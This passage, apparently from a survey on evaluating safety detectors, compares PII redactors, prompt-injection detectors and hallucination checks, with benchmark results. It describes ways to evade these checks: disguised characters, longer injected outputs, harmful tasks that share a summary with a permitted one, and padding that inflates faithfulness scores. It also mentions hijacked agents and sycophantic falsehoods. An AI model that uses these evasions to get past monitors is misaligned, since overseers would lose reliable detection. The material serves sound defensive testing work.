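Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the item at all and had the right type. They describe their figures as an optimistic upper bound for redaction, because a detector can overlap an item and still leave part of it visible. But requiring the right type can make the figures too low for redaction. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers and often treated a town as part of a longer street address. Both errors count as misses, although a redaction tool would have hidden the text.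 Qwen's low recall on card numbers and locations therefore probably overstates how much would have leaked. Its 14 unreadable outputs, 2.5% of the total, were complete failures under any scoring rule.

Presidio still caught every social security number because only the text around the numbers was messy, so its pattern still matched. Someone trying to evade detection would change the number itself. These results are therefore little evidence of performance on evasive cases, even for social security numbers.

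### Cleaning the text before matching

One defence against altered numbers is to undo the alteration before looking for PII. Negi and Beshane's tool, designed for assistants that read a shared screen, converts look-alike characters to ordinary ones, ignores spaces between groups of digits, and then applies its patterns. In a test with split-up digits, it hid 82.8% of the numbers, Presidio hid 18.3%, and a set of basic patterns without any cleaning hid none.

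Negi and Beshane note that Presidio's developers do not claim it can rejoin split numbers. They interpret the gap as a measure of how much cleaning helps against this kind of evasion, not as evidence that their detector is better in general. On alterations their tool was not built to undo, Presidio usually did as well or better. For example, Presidio hid 17.6% of Base64-encoded items, while their tool hid none.

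The same two researchers wrote the detector, the test cases and the program that decided whether a value was exposed, so all three may reflect the same assumptions. This let through one mistake, which they later caught. An early version of the test gave their tool a perfect score on text with invisible direction marks, because the marks surrounded the value instead of breaking it up. After they corrected the cases, the tool hid 8.7% of the values. A perfect score on one type of evasion is a good reason to check that the alteration worked.

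They later tested an expanded version of the tool on 480 synthetic screens, using text-recognition software to read the images. The software garbled 592 of the 1,560 planted passwords, keys and personal details beyond recovery, and the researchers excluded these instead of counting them as hidden. The tool hid 91.8% of the other 968, and Presidio hid 58.1%. On three types of screen not used to develop the tool, it hid 97.4%, but it also removed about 24% of the harmless words needed for the task. It deleted one server address every time, apparently because the text around it resembled an email address. Presidio hid 73.3% of people's names, compared with the tool's 49.2%.

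### Altered identifiers that the detector had caught

In *BodhiPromptShield*, Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) took PII that a detector had already caught, altered it in one of eight ways, and counted how often the detector then missed it. This count excludes PII that the detector would have missed without any alteration. They used text from 200 documents and compared a rule-based detector with a simple trained classifier.

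| Alteration | Newly missed by the rules | Newly missed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 99.7% | 0.8% |
| Digits as words | 65.9% | 28.2% |
| Look-alike letters | 65.4% | 0.2% |
| Full-width characters | 50.6% | 0.9% |
| Spaces within the item | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Digits in place of letters | 33.6% | 0.0% |
| Capitals and small letters swapped | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Extra separators | 0.0% | 0.0% |

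These miss rates cover only the PII that the detector caught before it was altered. To estimate recall on all altered items, we can multiply recall on the originals by the share of caught items that are still caught after the alteration. The classifier's recall on ordinary text was about 0.95, so with digits written as words it would be roughly 0.95 × (1 − 0.282) = 0.68. This assumes that the classifier catches items containing digits as often as other items, and that the alteration doesn't help it find any that it had missed.

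On ordinary text, the classifier's precision was only 0.36, and it removed about a fifth of the harmless text. It may seem robust to altered items partly because it masks anything unusual. Ma and colleagues report no test on matched hard negatives, which would settle this.

After the classifier processed the unaltered documents, 8.1% of the PII identifiers remained readable. Changing the underlying characters, such as by inserting invisible characters or substituting look-alikes, raised this to between 8.2% and 13.8%. Changing how words were divided or spelled raised it to between 45.5% and 72.9%.

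That last group seems to include spaces, separators and digits in place of letters, for which the table shows no new misses. Ma and colleagues don't explain how both results can be true. One possible explanation is any-overlap scoring. If spaces break a phone number into four pieces and the classifier masks one, this scoring counts a catch even though most of the number is still visible. Measuring how much of an identifier is hidden becomes more important the more an alteration breaks it up.

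A third detector, a transformer model trained to find PII, failed on different alterations. When identifiers contained invisible or full-width characters, it left about 90% of them readable. None of the detectors cleaned its input first, and Ma and colleagues suggest this as the easiest improvement.

A detector can hide every identifier and still leave the underlying facts exposed, like the reworded medical details in the AgentLeak benchmark. Ma and colleagues gave a language model documents that a detector had redacted and asked it to choose a missing value from four options of the same kind. When the detector had completely removed the value, the model still chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Recall on names and numbers doesn't measure this kind of leak, so testing for it requires separate cases in which the text reveals a private fact without stating it.

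## Testing prompt-injection detectors

Before writing injection cases, a tester has to decide what text the detector will check, which instructions count as bad, and whether the detector will also be given the user's request. Studies differ on all of these, which helps explain why the same detector can catch nearly every injection in one test and almost none in another.

### What to settle first

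Some prompt-injection detectors screen text before it reaches the model, while others read the record of an agent's tool calls and try to tell whether an attacker has taken control of the agent. The same run may need a different label for each kind. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) uses recorded AgentDojo runs in which an attacker had planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 2,294 runs and failed in 4,987. A detector that screens tool outputs should flag the planted text in all of these runs, but a detector of hijacked agents should flag only the 2,294 in which the attack succeeded.

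Many harmless tool outputs also contain instructions. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, give the example of a grammar checker that advises a writing assistant to simplify its sentences. They sort tool outputs into three classes by comparing them with the user's request. Suppose a seller asks an agent to improve the description of a kettle, and the agent calls a grammar checker:

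| What the tool returns | Class | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Two sentences are in the passive voice." | No instruction | Harmless |
| "Use the active voice in the second sentence." | Aligned instruction | Harmless |
| An instruction to advertise a different shop | Misaligned instruction | Bad |

Older benchmarks have few cases like the middle row, so a detector can score well by flagging every instruction. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write cases of all three classes for 80 imaginary agents in eight domains. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the tool outputs but missed 70% to 100% of the misaligned instructions, depending on the domain. DataSentinel, a 2025 detector, missed at most 31% but flagged 48% of the harmless outputs in one domain. Jia and colleagues' own detector made very few errors, even in domains left out of its training, but GPT-4o had written both its training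 and its test cases.

*SpanGuard* (2026) similarly separates finding an instruction from deciding whether it is authorised. The second step may be impossible without the user's request. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) mentions AgentDojo tasks that differ only in whether the agent should book the cheapest or the most expensive hotel. A detector that reads only the tool output can't determine which the user wanted. Testers can still include such cases, but they should report recall on them separately, because a detector may miss them only because it lacked the request.

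### Labelling tool outputs by replay

Liu built test cases from the text that tools return to agents. AgentDojo includes a known-correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded all 339 outputs from 97 tasks. The outputs are all harmless because the runs contained no planted text.

Liu then planted an attack everywhere a third party could write in the simulated environment, such as the description of a calendar event, and reran the same calls. Using this method, called differential replay, Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from the output of the clean run and as harmless if the two were identical. For example, a call that lists the day's appointments returns the planted description, while a call that changes a password returns the same confirmation as before.

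Liu first tried a simpler method, searching each output for the attack's exact words. This failed because AgentDojo reformats text when it writes an output, which breaks long attacks across lines. The search therefore labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless, and any detector that caught those outputs would have seemed to raise false alarms.

Differential replay works only if the tools return the same output each time. If an output includes the current time or a random order number, the two versions will differ even without an attack. A tester can check for this by running the clean calls twice. The label from differential replay shows that planted text reached the output, but not that any model would obey it.

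The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu took 62 attacks from the InjecAgent collection and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This produced 584 injected outputs to compare with 1,533 harmless ones. Liu also used BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

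### Results for fifteen detectors and two judges

Liu tested fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The two LLM judges were built on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small models from 2024. Unlike the detectors, the judges also saw the user's request. Liu could not include closed commercial detectors and did not test a frontier model as a judge.

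The first two numeric columns in the table show results on clean AgentDojo outputs at each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. The other columns show recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
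| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

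PIGuard had the highest recall on BIPIA but came thirteenth of the fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the detectors in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. A correlation of 0.28 means that the two benchmarks rank about 64% of detector pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. With only fifteen detectors, none of these correlations was statistically significant.

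False-positive rates were more consistent. Their rank correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, which means that about 84% of pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. But a low false-positive rate on ordinary prose did not predict a low rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench outputs.

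Much of the difference comes from formatting. AgentDojo labels each piece of data with a field name. When Liu removed these names, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. Sheltron accepts a marker that identifies the source of a text. It flagged 4.4% of harmless τ-bench outputs with the marker for tool results and 85.6% with a generic marker. Testers therefore need to copy the exact format and settings that the application will use.

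Shire and Kim found a similar problem when they changed the format of harmless prompts about security. They made three versions of each of 333 prompts: one wrapped in a data format, one surrounded by unrelated text, and one that opened like a system prompt. ProtectAI's detector flagged 45.3% of the altered prompts, compared with 21.6% of the larger set the originals came from. Another public detector, DeBERTa-PI, flagged all 999 altered prompts.

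Recall also varied with the attacker's aim. BIPIA sorts its attacks into five groups, and most detectors did worst on instructions to carry out a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these and the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, but no other detector or judge in Liu's breakdown caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the instructions to change the form of the answer, such as reversing its text, while the Qwen judge caught 1%. The judge did better on planted code, catching 61% to 69%. Liu's prompt told the judges to look for unrequested actions or tasks and to let through ordinary requests between people, and Liu didn't try other wordings. The prompt may therefore partly explain the judges' low recall.

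### The harmless half of the AgentDojo test

The 585 harmless outputs used to set each 1% threshold on AgentDojo are 195 outputs counted three times. Liu ran the same 339 calls with each of three attack templates, and each time the planted text changed 144 outputs and left 195 unchanged. About two distinct outputs therefore determine each threshold, rather than the six or so that a total of 585 would suggest. Liu calculated the confidence intervals as if all 585 outputs were separate, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

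The harmless half also leaves out the clean versions of the 144 injected outputs, which would have been the best hard negatives because they contain the same emails and appointments without the attack. Liu separately ran PIGuard on all 339 clean outputs. At its default threshold it flagged 100, including 39 of the 195 that have no injected version, so it must have flagged 61 of the other 144, or 42%.

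| Detector, default threshold | Clean twins flagged | Injected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 42% | 73% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 44% | 59% |

Both detectors flagged many of these outputs whether or not they contained an attack. ProtectAI's 59% recall looks much less useful given its 44% false-positive rate on the same emails and appointments. This matters less for Horizon-Labs, which flagged none of the 339 clean outputs. The τ-bench test doesn't have this gap, because its harmless half includes every clean output.

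### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 31% of the clean emails and 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. Liu's main results use only attacks from the test half, none of which were in the data, so PIGuard had not memorised them. But it had been trained on attacks written by the same people and planted in the same kinds of text. This is a legitimate way to train a detector, but it means that PIGuard's recall on BIPIA is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks in other kinds of text.

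The search also ruled out a large benefit to PIGuard from having seen an attack in another setting. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts. When Liu put the attacks in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of outputs with one of the other nine. A small benefit is still possible, because only about 85 outputs contained the nine new attacks if Liu used all the attacks equally often.

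Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks. A search of the public datasets in its training data found no attack text from any of the benchmarks, though it could find only exact copies and may have missed paraphrased attacks. The datasets did contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that detectors work on text similar in form to their training text. Most of the evidence for this comes from two detectors, because too little of the others' data is public to check.

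Retraining the same detector on different data provides more direct evidence. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, PIGuard's F1 on a set of planted instructions rose from 0.52 to 0.94 after one pass through training cases of the same kind. Its low initial score was therefore due to its training data rather than the model's size or design. But such gains may not extend to other kinds of cases. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on one set of attacks, the share it missed fell from 59% to zero. It then missed 85 of 100 attacks that had the same structure but different content.

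Fixing one cause of a detector's false alarms can leave others in place, as PIGuard's training shows. *InjecGuard* (2024), the paper that introduced PIGuard under an earlier name, reports that the developers fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. The developers then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless text containing those tokens and retrained the detector. This addressed false alarms caused by particular words, but PIGuard still raised many on tool outputs, partly because of their format.

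Detectors that read tool calls also do poorly on new benchmarks. Abbasi and colleagues trained five such detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent records, and tested them on AgentDojo. Their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Training the same designs on other AgentDojo tasks raised AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.996. The best design read the full text of the records and mostly recognised stock phrases. Five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a simple search for them had an AUROC of 0.998. A high score on AgentDojo may therefore mean only that a detector recognises a few attack templates.

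Some detectors trained on AgentDrift also relied on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker can control. When Abbasi and colleagues made the injected outputs longer, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer injections would still work on an agent.

Meta's AlignmentCheck prompts a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. It worked on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far more recent model. These figures may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. Under its standard decision rule, the Llama version caught 90.0% of hijacked runs and flagged 17.3% of harmless ones. If attackers hijacked 2% of runs, only 9.6% of the flagged runs would be real attacks.

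### A comparison that favoured PIGuard

In November 2025, Mozilla.ai compared ten injection detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and concluded that PIGuard was effective on BIPIA's emails and tables. Both tests used the same 11,248 prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix, as the harmless cases. The last row of the table follows from the other figures.

| PIGuard in Mozilla.ai's tests | Emails | Tables |
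|---|---|---|
| Injected cases | 11,250 | 22,550 |
| Recall | 96% | 94% |
| Precision | 79% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | about 26% | about 26% |

PIGuard's precision was higher on the tables only because that test had twice as many injections. Its recall in Mozilla.ai's test agrees with the 95.1% that Liu measured on BIPIA. Both studies found that PIGuard catches BIPIA's attacks, but Liu also found that this ability doesn't carry over to AgentDojo.

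The false-positive rates also differ because the tests used different kinds of harmless text. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 0.2% of the harmless cases in Liu's BIPIA test, which were clean emails, tables and programming answers like those in its training data. In Mozilla.ai's comparison, it flagged 26% of harmless general prompts. A reader could not have predicted from either figure that PIGuard would flag 29.5% of clean AgentDojo outputs.

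All of Mozilla.ai's injected cases were emails or tables and all its harmless ones were prompts, so a detector could reach 100% recall on the emails by flagging every one. Three detectors did reach 100%, and their precision implies that they also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. Liu excluded one of the three, deepset's detector, because it had flagged every passage of ordinary software documentation. Running the detectors on BIPIA's emails without the attacks would have shown whether they were detecting injections.

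### Adding the user's question

Many applications search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question, then give the model the question and the passages. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a detector with about 0.5 billion parameters to read the question and the passage together. Rai used 659 synthetic cases to compare it with detectors that read only the passage.

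| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.688 | 0.129 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.888 | 0.070 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.900 | 0.690 |
| Rai's detector, question and passage | 0.994 | 0.026 |
| Rai's detector, question removed | 0.987 | 0.038 |
| Rai's detector, wrong question | 0.990 | 0.085 |

The first Prompt Guard, from 2024, caught slightly more attacks than ProtectAI's detector but flagged about ten times as many harmless passages, including documentation and how-to text. This result doesn't apply to Prompt Guard 2, which flagged less than 1% of Liu's harmless tool outputs.

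Giving Rai's detector a question from a different case raised its false alarms on the 342 harmless cases from 9 to 29, but removing the question raised them only to 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of its advantage over the other detectors must therefore have come from something other than the question, probably from training on cases made by the same generator as the test cases.

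Rai also tested 120 pairs of passages that share a sentence. In one passage the sentence is ordinary documentation, and in the other it tries to take over the assistant. Rai's detector labelled both passages correctly in 75.0% of pairs and ProtectAI's in 54.2%. Prompt Guard did so in only 9.2%, because it usually flagged both. Such pairs are a good test for detectors that react to particular phrases, but they don't isolate the effect of the question, because the rest of the passage changes too. ProtectAI's detector labelled more than half of the pairs correctly without seeing any question. Running Rai's detector on the pairs with the question removed would have shown how much the question helped, but Rai reports that comparison only for the main test set.

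Giving a detector the user's request can make it perform worse if it wasn't trained to use the request. Sheltron can accept the request as an extra input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu supplied the request, Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, its false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

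Some planted text contains no instruction for a detector to find. Rai tried 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a collection of false statements written to make a model give a wrong answer, and the detector caught only 0.7% of them. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that an injection can amount to disinformation when the attacker's task matches the user's task. Testers should keep such cases out of the main recall figure unless the detector is meant to check facts.

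### A benchmark with three levels of difficulty

Wang and colleagues built a three-tier benchmark to test defences against less familiar attacks. The easy tier repeats attacks from existing benchmarks. The medium tier adds new types, such as instructions hidden in structured data, split into pieces, or framed as emotional appeals or fiction. The hard tier uses the same types in prompts that contain several tasks. Of the eight defences they tested, the table shows DataSentinel, a fine-tuned detector, and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injections.

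| Tier | DataSentinel: recall | DataSentinel: false-positive rate | PromptArmor: recall | PromptArmor: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Medium | 45% | 40% | 88% | not stated |
| Hard | 72% | 100% | 65% | 12% |

DataSentinel flagged every harmless prompt on the hard tier and still missed some attacks, so it did worse there than a program that flags everything, even though its recall seems to recover. Four defences that rely on special prompt wording did even worse on the medium tier, flagging every harmless prompt and missing 88% to 99% of the attacks. A detector that had stopped working would flag similar shares of harmless prompts and attacks, so results this close to the exact opposite of the labels suggest a problem with the labels or the scoring.

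DataSentinel missed 66.7% of attacks on the benchmark as a whole, but no more than 55% in any tier. An average can't exceed all of its parts, so the overall and tier figures must come from different cases or settings. The tiered design is still useful, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much harder each tier is.

Wang and colleagues' own detector, also called PromptSleuth, has a language model summarise the developer's instructions and the user's prompt as short task descriptions. It flags the prompt if any of its tasks is unrelated to the developer's. With GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, it missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks on their benchmark and flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts. On AgentDojo, it missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, it flagged 14.5% of the harmless prompts on their benchmark, because the model sometimes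 mistook text inside the user's data for a task.

An attacker who knew how this detector worked could choose a harmful task with the same short description as the permitted one. For example, both hotel bookings might be summarised as "book hotel". A tester could write more such cases by keeping the type of task and changing only a detail, such as the price, recipient or date.

Attackers can also try to evade detectors by disguising characters. Shire and Kim tested 405 injections that used digits in place of letters, look-alike characters or invisible characters. ProtectAI's detector caught 90.6% of these, compared with 85.8% of injections in the ordinary test set. It may have flagged the prompts because of the disguise itself, as it did with Akhi's encoded prompts. Shire and Kim's set had no harmless prompts disguised in the same ways to rule this out.

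## Testing hallucination checks

Some hallucination checks test whether an answer is faithful, meaning that a supplied source supports it. Others test whether it is factual, meaning that it is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the two conflict. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is true but unfaithful.

A company's support bot usually needs a faithfulness check. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer should come from the company's documents, because a model may use details from its training data about an old plan or a different one. The tester has to label cases by the standard the detector is meant to apply. Otherwise, a factuality check that correctly passes a true claim the source doesn't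 support will be marked as having missed a hallucination.

### Comparing claims with the source

A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is. Yu and colleagues' detector checks entailment claim by claim:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims without seeing the source. It keeps negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may".
2. A program divides the source into overlapping windows of a few sentences.
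3. A language model compares each claim with each window and decides whether the window entails it, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The program combines these verdicts. A contradiction in any window outweighs everything else, and otherwise one supporting window is enough.
5. A language model checks each claim again against the whole source, using the earlier result only as a hint about where to look.
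6. The program flags the answer if the source contradicts or fails to support any claim.

On 408 answers with revised labels, this detector had a recall of 71.8% and a precision of 84.5%.

The fifth step matters when the evidence is spread out. Suppose section 4 of a returns policy allows returns, but section 11 exempts the goods listed in an appendix from section 4, and the appendix includes kettles. The window containing section 4 seems to support the claim that a customer can return a kettle, and no other window contradicts it on its own. A tester can write cases like this for any detector that reads a long source in pieces.

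Other evasive cases slightly change a claim the source supports. Suppose the source reads "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days of delivery. Refunds usually arrive within 5 working days."

| Change | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | You have 30 days from delivery to return an unused kettle. | Supported |
| Quantity | You have 30 working days from delivery to return an unused kettle. | Unsupported |
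| Scope | You have 30 days from delivery to return any kettle. | Unsupported |
| Certainty, stronger | Your refund will arrive within 5 working days. | Unsupported |
| Certainty, weaker | Your refund may arrive within 5 working days. | Supported |
| New number | You can still return an unused kettle that arrived 20 days ago. | Supported |

The last two rows are hard negatives. A detector that flags every change of certainty or every number missing from the source would wrongly flag them. The certainty labels allow a summary to be less certain than its source but not more certain, a rule that *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives to LLM judges.

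### When a judge relies on what it knows

An LLM judge can read a source and an answer and decide whether the source supports the answer, but it may judge the answer by its own knowledge instead. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, using pairs of summaries in which the source supported only one. The judge gave the unsupported summary a higher score in 0.2% of pairs when the source was true, and in about 3% when the source was false and the unsupported summary happened to be true.

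The judge still ranked most pairs correctly, but the gap between the two scores narrowed, making it harder to choose a threshold that separates them. A tester can write similar cases from sources that depart from common practice. For example, if a shop allows 21 days for returns and most shops allow 30, the judge may accept an answer that promises 30 days.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

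Some methods look for errors without comparing the answer with a source. SelfCheckGPT asks a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and checks whether the new answers support the original one. Semantic entropy groups the repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

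If four of five answers give 30 days and one gives 60, the entropy is about 0.50. If all five give 60 days, it is zero, the same as if all five were right. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such a mistake a self-consistent error if 15 further answers all have the same meaning as the original wrong one. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that these methods suit errors in which the model lacks the relevant fact, because its answers then tend to vary.

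To test SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy properly, a tester has to collect errors the model made itself, and report recall separately for the errors it repeats when asked again. Both methods use repeated answers from the model, and these would mostly still be correct if the tester planted an error in a correct answer. SelfCheckGPT would catch the planted error easily because the repeated answers contradict it. Semantic entropy wouldn't change, since it depends only on the repeated answers.

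### Probes of internal states

As a model reads or writes text, each of its layers represents each word fragment as a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers, the model's internal states, as input. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes building one by running the model on statements already labelled true or false, recording its internal states, and training the classifier to predict the labels. The probe can then score new statements. Probing requires access to the internal states, which suppliers of closed models rarely provide.

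False statements can evade a probe when they differ in form from its training examples. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) notes that one early set of probes failed even on negated versions of their training statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kinds of statement they were trained on. Probes trained on other kinds failed to detect sycophantic falsehoods, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, but probes trained on all kinds together detected them.

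### Harmless sentences that raise the score

Ramprasad and Wallace tested six detectors that score how well a source supports a summary. They added text with no factual content to the summaries, using either phrases common in high-scoring summaries or a sentence asserting that the summary was accurate. This raised the scores from four detectors, SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error did. The GPT-4o-mini judge's scores hardly changed.

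In one example, chosen for its large effect, AlignScore's rating of an unchanged claim rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after padding. A developer who flags ratings below 0.5 would have caught the original but missed the padded version.

These are changes in average scores, so we can't infer from them how far recall would fall. If padding raises the scores of good and bad summaries equally, the detector still ranks them in the same order and AUROC stays the same, but at a fixed threshold the detector misses more errors and raises fewer false alarms. A tester should therefore pad the harmless cases too and keep the threshold chosen on ordinary text. Checking claims one by one should also help, because a harmless sentence then can't offset an unsupported claim elsewhere in the answer.

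MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences rewritten with a negation, even when the meaning stayed the same. Rewrites that keep the meaning therefore make good hard negatives.

Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a simple classifier on surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. All six detectors did worse on the summaries that this classifier confidently got wrong. A tester can use the same method to find cases where word overlap is misleading.

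### Planted errors and unprompted ones

According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), many benchmarks use planted errors because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, and they vary between models. *Mycelium* (2026) describes a compromise in which the tester doesn't write the errors but makes the model more likely to produce its own. For example, a tester could remove the section on postage from a returns policy and then ask the model who pays for postage.

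*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on two kinds of error. HaluEval contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was prompted to produce, while RAGTruth and the paper's own benchmark, TRIVIA+, contain errors that models made unprompted. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy.

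| Detector | Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HaluEval (planted) | 87% | 24% | 0.825 |
| | RAGTruth | 86% | 21% | 0.617 |
| | TRIVIA+ | 82% | 29% | 0.694 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on each set | HaluEval (planted) | 99% | 0.1% | 0.996 |
| | RAGTruth | 70% | 9% | 0.671 |
| | TRIVIA+ | 77% | 30% | 0.663 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HaluEval (planted) | 86% | 12% | 0.869 |
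| | RAGTruth | 92% | 73% | 0.346 |
| | TRIVIA+ | 73% | 23% | 0.675 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that planted errors are easier to detect. This is clearly right for the trained detector, Mistral-7B, which learned a style that answers written to be wrong seem to share. But the judge's recall and false-positive rate were almost the same on HaluEval and RAGTruth. Its F1 was lower on RAGTruth mainly because only about 18% of the answers there were bad, compared with half in HaluEval, and precision falls when fewer answers are bad. Planted errors therefore made detection easier mainly for the detector trained on them. This may not hold for other tasks, since in DetailVerifyBench even models with no special training found far fewer real errors than planted ones.

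A detector can also learn to recognise machine-written text instead of errors. *Lost in Speech* (2026) tested two detectors trained on planted errors in Russian and Kazakh news. When a model rewrote truthful Russian articles without changing any facts, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 35% to 100%. The other flagged 59% of the rewritten truthful articles and 89% of those with planted errors, so it had learned to detect some errors as well as machine-written style. If a model writes the test cases that contain errors, the tester should have it rewrite the error-free ones too.

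Training on planted errors can produce a detector that finds real ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector based on Qwen3-32B was trained on errors planted in reviews of scientific papers. It caught all 20 real errors among 1,161 reviews from a different conference, at a false-positive rate of 22.1%. With only 20 errors, the 95% interval for recall is 84% to 100%. That false-positive rate works out to about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of the flagged reviews contained a real error.

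### FaithBench and its 50% accuracy

FaithBench was an early test of detectors on difficult errors that models had made without being asked to. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries by ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the articles whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most. Eleven people, most of them specialists, then labelled the summaries. Detectors were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the detector lets through. Guessing gives 50%. Most detectors scored near that, and the best, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 57.7%.

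Bao and colleagues favoured cases on which detectors disagreed, which pushes this figure towards 50%. If two detectors disagree on a case, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on a set of only such cases is 50%, even if each is right 95% of the time on ordinary text. If five detectors split three to two, either 40% or 60% of them are right. Bao and colleagues did not limit their set to disagreements, since they kept all ten summaries of an article if at least seven had caused disagreement.

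The selection can't be the only cause, because detectors that weren't used to select the cases also did poorly. Three versions of MiniCheck had balanced accuracies between 50.5% and 55.0%, but they may have had the same weaknesses as the five detectors that were used. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to difficult summaries.

### Newer results

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on FaithBench and three less selective sets of summaries. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy when it judged a whole summary at once. Both LLM judges used the same prompt.

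| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million parameters | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini-high | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

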